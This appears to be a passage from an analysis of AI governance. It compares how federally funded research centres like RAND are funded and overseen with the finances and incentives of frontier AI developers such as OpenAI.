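RAND has no shareholders who could press it for profit, but it also can't raise money by selling shares if an agency stops funding it. Its net assets without donor restrictions were $251 million in September 2025, enough to cover less than six months of spending even if it could turn all of them into cash. Donations rose from $33 million to $97 million in a year, and RAND says it uses philanthropic money for questions too big, complex or new for its clients. But donors had restricted about three-quarters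 of that $97 million to particular purposes or periods, so RAND's trustees could not freely use it to replace a lost contract.

The rules also give the sponsor the job of judging whether the centre is independent. An agency that dislikes a centre's advice still conducts its review, and the agency's head decides whether to renew the agreement. A long agreement gives researchers some protection between reviews. RAND has run its Air Force centre since 1946, which suggests that sponsors do not routinely drop a centre over one unwelcome report, but this record does not show how often researchers softened a report to please the sponsor.

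Sponsors do not always have the information they need to hold a centre to its purpose. In 2022, government auditors found that the Pentagon office responsible for the department's research centres did not receive yearly information on their performance. Replacing an operator can also be difficult. The Department of Energy brought in a new contractor to run the Los Alamos laboratory in 2018 after health and safety problems, but the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous management.

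### Why AI developers could not simply copy the centres

| | Federally funded research centre | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | From about $4 million to $4.6 billion of federal research spending in 2024 | About $34 billion of spending at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Equity | No investors in the centre's research | Investors, founders and staff hold valuable shares |
| Competition | Barred from competing for most federal contracts | Competes for customers, staff, chips and capital |
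| If the main funder leaves | Another agency takes over, or the centre closes | Other investors, suppliers or customers may step in, on their own terms |
| Who enforces the mission | The sponsoring agency, with pressure from Congress | Founders, or a mission body where one exists, and for OpenAI two attorneys general |

OpenAI spent more in 2025 than all 41 centres spent in federal research money in 2024. Sponsoring one frontier developer on these terms would therefore more than double the programme's spending. Without that money, a developer that agreed to stop competing would lose its customers and then its researchers.

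The charities in the New York and urban surveys are further from AI developers in size, and their trustees and staff own no shares. Guo found weaker boards where government funding was heavier, which is more striking because nobody could get rich by giving way to the funder. At OpenAI in 2023, employees who wanted to sell their shares added a pressure that these charities never face. Microfinance is closer to OpenAI in this respect, since Compartamos's managers owned nearly a quarter of the bank.

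AI developers have more possible sources of income than a research centre does. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it earned so little from government contracts. A developer with the Pentagon as its only sponsor would have had to accept "all lawful uses" or shut down. The centres' rules protect a purpose that the sponsor wants, so they would do little to help a developer whose mission requires it to refuse the sponsor.

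Some individual rules would be easier to borrow. A developer could set a threshold like the Department of Energy's 20%, above which directors with no stake in the deal would review dealings with any one customer or supplier. About 31% of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, so even a 30% threshold would have required a review. The department can enforce its threshold because it pays for the laboratories' main work. OpenAI's reviewing directors would still need another supplier with enough capacity before they could reject a deal with Microsoft.
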